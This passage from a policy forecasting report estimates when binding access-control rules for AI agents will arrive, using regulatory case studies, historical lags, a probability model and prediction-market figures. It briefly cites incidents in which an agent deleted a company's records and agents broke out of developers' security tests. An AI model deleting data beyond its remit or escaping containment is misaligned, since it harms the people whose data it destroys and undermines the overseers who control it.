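Statutes can also refer to guidance. Nevada's payment card law requires businesses to follow it, while Ohio rewards those that do. Since 2018, an Ohio business that follows a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, has had a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. When the framework changes, the business has a year to comply with the new version or it loses the defence. New NIST text on agents could therefore influence Ohio companies without a new state law.

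International standards could spread rules between countries in a similar way. The ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, is drafting a recommendation called *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*, with a target date of March 2027. China Mobile and a Chinese ministry support it. ITU recommendations are voluntary until a country writes them into law. China Mobile is helping to write both this recommendation and the compulsory Chinese standard, so the two may well be similar.

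### Where an access rule arguably exists already

Several binding rules limit access for software in general, which includes agents. The clearest European example is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. Its detailed rules require these firms to grant access by least privilege, avoid shared accounts where possible, and review access at least every six months for systems that support critical functions. New York's financial regulator has a comparable rule that limits each user to the confidential data the job requires. Its stricter provisions for powerful accounts expressly cover accounts that software uses.

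The American rules on health records and the card industry's requirements belong in the same group. All of them came from worries about people and ordinary programs. They don't mention agents, so they fail condition 6 unless a regulator publishes guidance that applies them to agents. That guidance could be a few pages long and wouldn't need a vote or a public consultation, but it would still have to pass the test of causation.

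| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Whom it binds | Kind of outcome | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Implementation Opinions | Published May 2026 | Nobody directly | Policy | None set |
| China | Compulsory standard on agent security | Approved as a project | Providers of agents to the public | Possibly an access rule | Due about December 2027 |
| EU | AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Law, postponed | Developers of high-risk systems | General duties, one access rule | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
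| EU | DORA | In force | Financial firms | Access rule that doesn't name agents | None |
| United States | NIST catalogue and planned overlays | Catalogue in use, overlays in development | Federal agencies and their cloud suppliers | Access rule that may come to name agents | None set |
| California, New York, Illinois | Laws on advanced models | California's in force | Developers of the most powerful models | Mainly reporting and risk management | 1 January 2027 (New York) |
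| New York | Financial cybersecurity regulation | In force | Licensed financial firms | Access rule that doesn't name agents | None |
| Five Eyes | Joint guidance on adopting agents | Published 2026 | Nobody | Advice | None |
| Singapore | Governance framework for agents | Published January 2026 | Nobody | Advice | None |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk in finance | Proposed November 2025 | Financial firms, through supervision | General duty | A year after the final text |

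A European bank that gives an agent a login to its payment system must already justify that access and review it twice a year. Most small software companies have no such duty. The Massachusetts data security regulation might have applied to PocketOS, since it covers anyone who stores a Massachusetts resident's name with a driving licence number, and car-rental firms routinely collect both. But that regulation is about who may see personal records, so it is poorly suited to a token whose most harmful use was deleting them.

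## Estimating when binding access rules will arrive

The case studies show roughly how long a binding rule takes to arrive after an incident. A simple model can combine those lags with assumptions about how often incidents happen and how often they lead to rules. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the model shows which ones most affect the estimate.

### How long earlier rules took

The table counts months from when the incident became public. "Adoption" refers to the text that specified what organisations had to do, which can come well after the statute, as it did with Sarbanes-Oxley. A dash means nobody published a formal proposal first.

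| Incident and rule | Proposal | Adoption | Compliance due |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New statute** | | | |
| Teale breach: California notification law | Before the incident | 4 | 13 |
| TJX breach: Massachusetts data security regulation | Between 7 and 20 | 20 | 37 |
| Enron: audit standard under Sarbanes-Oxley | 24 | 29 | 37 |
| 2003 blackout: grid cyber standards | 47 | 53 | 77–88 |
| *Median (range)* | *16–22 (before the incident to 47)* | *25 (4–53)* | *37 (13–88)* |
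| **Existing authority** | | | |
| Flash crash: pauses in share trading | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colonial Pipeline: second TSA directive | – | 2 | 2 |
| Metcalf attack: grid physical security standard | 15 | 19 | 30 |
| Knight Capital: Regulation SCI | 7 | 27 | 39 |
| Uber death: crash-reporting order | – | 39 | 40 |
| *Median (range)* | *7 (0–15)* | *19 (1–39)* | *30 (1–40)* |
| **Private standard** | | | |
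| SSL flaw: payment card standard 3.1 | – | 6 | 44 |

The SEC's market access rule is missing because the SEC drafted it before the flash crash. The private group has only one case, so it has no meaningful median. The medians for the other two groups aren't very robust. The median for existing authority falls from 19 months to nine if the Metcalf case is measured from the national newspaper report instead of the attack.

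All ten incidents in the table led to rules, so it can help estimate how long rules take to arrive but not how likely they are. It omits the Target and Equifax breaches because Congress never passed a general security law after them. The table also leaves out unfinished rules, which makes the lags look too short. The reporting regulation that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack was still pending after 66 months. Including it would raise the median for adoption under a new statute from 25 months to 29.

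### A model with two routes to a rule

An access rule can follow an incident or anticipate one. Suppose serious incidents occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and each leads to an access rule with probability $p$. The lag between an incident and the rule it leads to is at most $s$ years with probability $F(s)$. Anticipatory rules arrive separately, at a hazard rate of $\alpha$ a year.

Take an incident that happens $u$ years from now. The chance that it has led to a rule by year $t$ is $p$ times $F(t-u)$, because the rule has only $t-u$ years to arrive. Adding this up over every possible date gives the expected number of incident-led rules by year $t$:

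$$\lambda p\int_0^t F(t-u)\,du = \lambda p\int_0^t F(s)\,ds$$

If incidents arrive at random and independently, the number of rules follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of getting none is $e$ raised to minus the expected number. The chance of no anticipatory rule is $e^{-\alpha t}$. Multiplying the two gives

$$P(\text{no rule by } t)=\exp\left(-\alpha t-\lambda p\int_0^t F(s)\,ds\right)$$

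Suppose there are two serious incidents a year ($\lambda = 2$), each has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a rule ($p = 0.1$), the lag is fixed at one year, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Over three years, only incidents in the first two years have time to produce a rule, so the integral equals 2. The exponent is −(0.1 × 3) − (2 × 0.1 × 2) = −0.7, so the chance of at least one rule within three years is $1 - e^{-0.7}$, or about 50%.

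The first year, when only an anticipatory rule can arrive, contributes 9.5 percentage points of the 50%. After that, the combined hazard rate is 0.3 a year, two thirds of it from incidents, which adds another 41 points. Incident-led rules arriving first account for about 27 of the 50 points, and anticipatory rules arriving first for about 23. The probability for the sample question is slightly higher than 27%, at 33%, because it includes cases where an incident-led rule arrives after an anticipatory one.

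With $p = 0.02$ and everything else unchanged, the total falls to about 32%, most of it from anticipatory rules.

The forecast for the incident route depends only on the product of $\lambda$ and $p$. Twenty minor incidents a year with a 1% chance each give the same forecast as two serious ones with a 10% chance each. Forecasters who disagree about what counts as a serious incident can therefore still agree on the forecast if they adjust $p$ to match.

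The model assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely, that each has the same chance of producing a rule whatever happened before, and that incidents don't affect anticipatory rules. None of these assumptions is quite true. The WorldCom scandal was more likely to produce a rule because it followed Enron, and a break-in in 2027 could speed up a standard that Chinese officials were already drafting. A constant $\alpha$ also poorly describes a standard with a due date.

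### Incidents whose lag is already running

The formula starts from today, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026. Suppose incident $i$ became public $a_i$ years ago and has not yet led to a rule. The chance that it still hasn't done so $t$ years from now is

$$\frac{1-p_iF(a_i+t)}{1-p_iF(a_i)}$$

The denominator accounts for the time that has passed without a rule. A forecaster can include past incidents by multiplying the earlier probability of no rule by one such factor for each incident.

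The Hugging Face attack became public in July 2026, about five months ago and 29 months before the end of 2028. Three of the ten adoption lags in the table are five months or less, and eight are 29 months or less. With $p = 0.1$, the factor is 0.92 / 0.97, or about 0.95, so the attack has about a 5% chance of leading to an access rule between now and the end of 2028.

At least eight incidents from 2026 appear to meet the sample question's first three conditions. If all eight were independent and like the Hugging Face incident, they would give a combined 35% chance. Adding new incidents at $\lambda = 2$, with the lags from the table, would raise that to 44%. But six of the eight were break-ins during developers' own security tests, and most of those came to light in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, so it seems more reasonable to count three shocks: the PocketOS deletion, the Medicare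 breach and the test escapes. That gives 28%, while counting everything in 2026 as a single shock gives 19%.

### Estimates by jurisdiction

A single $p$ for the whole world hides large differences between governments. The ranges below are this report's estimates for the period to 31 December 2028, based more on judgement than calculation. The "any cause" column gives the chance of a binding access rule that covers AI agents by name or through official guidance. The next column gives the chance that an incident caused by an AI agent leads to such a rule.

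| Who | Any cause | Because of an incident | Likeliest outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 45–70% | 4–12% | Compulsory standard with some access requirements, from December 2027 to mid-2028 | The project has approval and a deadline |
| European Union | 10–25% | 3–8% | General duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Officials regard the existing rules as sufficient |
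| Australia | 12–30% | 10–25% | Reporting duty and general security duty, enacted in late 2027 or 2028 | The government has promised a bill but not its wording |
| US federal statute | 3–10% | 2–7% | No general law, or a reporting duty in 2028 | Few bills pass, and the leading ones are about developers' risk management |
| US states | 20–45% | 10–30% | More reporting laws, in 2027 | There are many legislatures, and they copy each other |
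| US sector regulators and federal purchasing | 10–30% | 4–12% | Guidance on how existing rules apply to agents, in 2027 | The powers exist, but most regulators need a reason to use them |
| Card networks | 10–25% | 1–4% | More guidance, in 2027 | The current standard already limits software accounts |

The 60% estimate for China is the product of two guesses. The compulsory standard is due around the end of 2027, which leaves a year for delays, so there is perhaps an 80% chance that it is published by the end of 2028. There is maybe a 75% chance that the final text is specific enough to count as an access rule. The figure in the incident column is far lower because the standard would also have to pass the causal test.

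In Australia, by contrast, the uncertainty is whether the country will adopt an access rule at all, since almost any rule it adopts would follow from the Medicare breach. The parliamentary committee has a broad remit, and its report is due on 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie. The government has to hold an election by mid-2028. Australia has about an 80% chance of passing an act of some kind by the end of 2028. If it does, there is about a one-in-four chance that the act, or a standard made under it, will set specific limits on agents' permissions.

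In the United States, Democrats are due to control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm results could bring a federal standard. President Trump can still veto a bill, and most of the proposals with support from both parties don't deal with permissions. On 19 November two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from developers of the most advanced models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The bill's text isn't finished, but the outline combines a reporting rule with a general duty, so Congress could pass the year's most ambitious AI bill without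 creating an access rule. The annual defence bill still looks like the better route to one.

State laws don't count in the sample question, but they could reach many more businesses than a rule for federal contractors. If ten active legislatures each had a 2% chance of passing an access law in 2027 and again in 2028, the chance that at least one would do so is 33%. For sector regulators, suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent seriously disrupts a pipeline, railway, bank or exchange early enough for the regulator to respond. If the regulator then has a 40% chance of adopting a public access rule, the chance of both the incident and the rule is 8%.

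If we leave out the states and allow 7% for the rest of the G20, the midpoints of the incident column combine to about 43%, assuming the outcomes are independent. If they all depended on the same political conditions, the total could be as low as Australia's figure of about 18%. This report's estimate for the sample question is 30%, with a plausible range of 20–40%. The model with three shocks gave nearly the same answer, but this is weak confirmation because the same judgements shaped both estimates.

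### Published forecasts

Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket, Kalshi and the Forecasting Research Institute have published forecasts on AI law or AI harm, but none addresses the sample question. The closest are about whether the United States will regulate AI at all, and most of those expire at the end of 2026.

The wording of Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* comes closest to access rules. A law would count, whatever the reason for it, if it stopped AI systems from "interfacing with other applications" or performing actions on the web in certain cases, required human oversight, or banned the release of a model. Traders put the chance at 28% in May 2026, with about $98,000 traded. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* reproduces similar rules from the exchange Kalshi, where the price was 32% in March.

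On Metaculus, where people make forecasts without betting money, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21% in late July, with 820 forecasters. The criteria, given in Manifold's version of the question, mention "access controls". But they exclude federal purchasing rules and any requirement that doesn't depend on a model's general capability, so a law that made every business limit its agents' permissions would resolve the question No. Manifold's version stood at 26% in May, so the Hugging Face disclosure on 16 July doesn't seem to have made forecasters much more confident, though the two sites have different users. The smaller markets also react strongly to news. One automated trader on Manifold raised its estimate from 12% to 45% in seven weeks, largely because the White House was studying an order to vet new models.

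The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good forecasting record, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The export controls on Anthropic's models two days after the survey closed did not count, because the models were already public. Some respondents expected a later date because governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology, not its release. If they are right, access rules should come sooner than release restrictions.

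In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event does happen, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, or 3–4% a year, which is good enough here although multiplying medians is not strictly valid. The damage threshold is more than 200 times Knight Capital's loss. Disasters of that size are too rare to matter much to a forecast that ends in 2028, so any incident that leads to an access rule by then will probably be smaller.

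These forecasts are hard to reconcile. Polymarket's 28% with seven and a half months left implies a hazard rate of about 0.5 a year. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) shows a forecast of about 35% for mandatory US safety checks on AI models by 20 January 2029, which implies only 0.13 a year. The questions are worded differently, and a great deal happened between August 2025 and May 2026. Prediction markets also tend to overprice unlikely events, because traders who bet against them tie up money for months to earn very little. The 3–10% estimate for a federal statute is rightly well below all of these figures, because most laws that would satisfy those questions would not limit agents' permissions.

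### How well forecasters predict legislation

There is little evidence on AI law in particular. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus in early December 2025 was a 1% chance that, before 2026, the US would enact a law regulating AI systems or their development. Polymarket's question on whether the US would enact an AI safety bill in 2025 resolved No, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025*. In Europe, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posed the question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models* while the Act was still being negotiated. The community's last forecast was 99%, and the question resolved Yes in July 2024.

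These results are consistent with good forecasting, but the tests were easy. With 26 days left and no bill close to passing, 1% was an obvious answer, and the EU had published its Act by the time the question resolved. Forecasts made a year or two earlier would be more informative. Judging them would still take many questions, because one outcome can't show whether 10% or 30% was the better forecast. Over 20 similar questions, a true rate of 10% would produce about two laws and a rate of 30% about six, but nobody has run that many comparable questions on AI law.

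In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017), John Nay used machine learning to predict which of nearly 70,000 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015 would become law. Only 2,513 did, or 3.6%. For newly introduced bills, context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, predicted the outcome better than the text did. Later in the process, the current text predicted it better. A forecaster should therefore give some weight to Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, joining the majority in January. Once a committee starts to amend a bill on agents, the amendments will matter more.

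### What moves the answer most

The question's wording affects the estimate more than anything else. A question about announcements would already resolve Yes because of Australia. A binding duty on AI developers because of an incident, including a duty to report, has about an 80% chance by the end of 2028. An access rule for agents, whatever its cause, has about a 70% chance, mostly because of China. That falls to 30% if an incident must be the cause, and to about 10% if organisations must also have to comply by the end of 2028. For an incident that became public in July 2026, eight of the ten lags in the table would allow adoption by the end of 2028, but only three would allow compliance.

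The next table returns to the three-year example and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of a rule within three years |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| $p = 0.02$ | 32% |
| $p = 0.23$, the share of major Swiss floods that changed policy | 70% |
| Adoption lags from the historical cases | 45% |
| $\lambda = 3$ | 59% |
| $\lambda$ starts at 2 and doubles every year | 69% |
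| No anticipatory rules ($\alpha = 0$) | 33% |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 73% |
| Incidents come in fours, and each group counts as one | 33% |

The value of $p$ is the least certain input. No agent incident has yet led to an access rule, and the share of Swiss floods that changed policy is a poor guide to software. Values from 0.02 to 0.23 are defensible, and going from one end of that range to the other changes the answer by 38 percentage points.

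Faster AI progress would affect the forecast mainly by raising $\lambda$. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives some idea of how much the speed of progress might matter. Experts expected reported US cybercrime losses in 2031 to be $70 billion if AI progress is rapid, about 50% more than the $46 billion they expected if it is slow. If agent incidents increased by the same proportion, $\lambda$ would rise from 2 to 3 and the chance of a rule from 50% to 59%. Faster progress would shorten the lags much less, because ministers would still have to consult people and win votes. More frequent incidents might also lower $p$ as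 officials get used to them, and if $\lambda$ doubled while $p$ halved, the forecast would not change.

Correlation between incidents could raise or lower the estimated chance of a rule. The disclosures that followed the Hugging Face attack came in a group because one discovery led companies to look for others, and Fischer and Presta observe that companies still decide what to report and when. If officials respond once to each group, the effective number of incidents is much smaller. But a group may attract more attention than its incidents would separately. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" of lawsuits and investigations after the disclosures of 2026. If $p$ were 0.02 for an isolated incident but 0.2 for one within a year of another, as WorldCom was after Enron, the chance of a rule within three years would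 be around 60%.

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones, would have little direct effect on the sample question because state rules don't count, but it could greatly change the estimate for the states. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* describes the task force set up to challenge those laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt to override those laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress clearly can override them by passing a statute that expressly pre-empts them.

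How much a federal statute would lower the estimate for the states depends on its scope. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A state could probably still require a car-rental software company to narrow its coding agent's permissions, because that is a rule about use. It probably couldn't tell OpenAI how to contain agents during tests, which a legislature might want to do after the Hugging Face incident. If enacted, a draft like this would lower the estimate for the states only slightly, to perhaps 15–40%, while a ban on all state AI laws would lower it to below 5%.

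Neither version is likely to pass soon. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written before the midterms, argues that Republicans would need several Democratic senators to pass a pre-emption bill by the normal route, and would have to offer a substantive federal policy in return. It predicted that there would most likely be no deal. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors now propose a federal minimum that states could exceed. If Congress did reach a deal, the federal policy would probably contain reporting and risk management duties like those in both of these proposals, so the country could lose some state access rules without gaining a national one.
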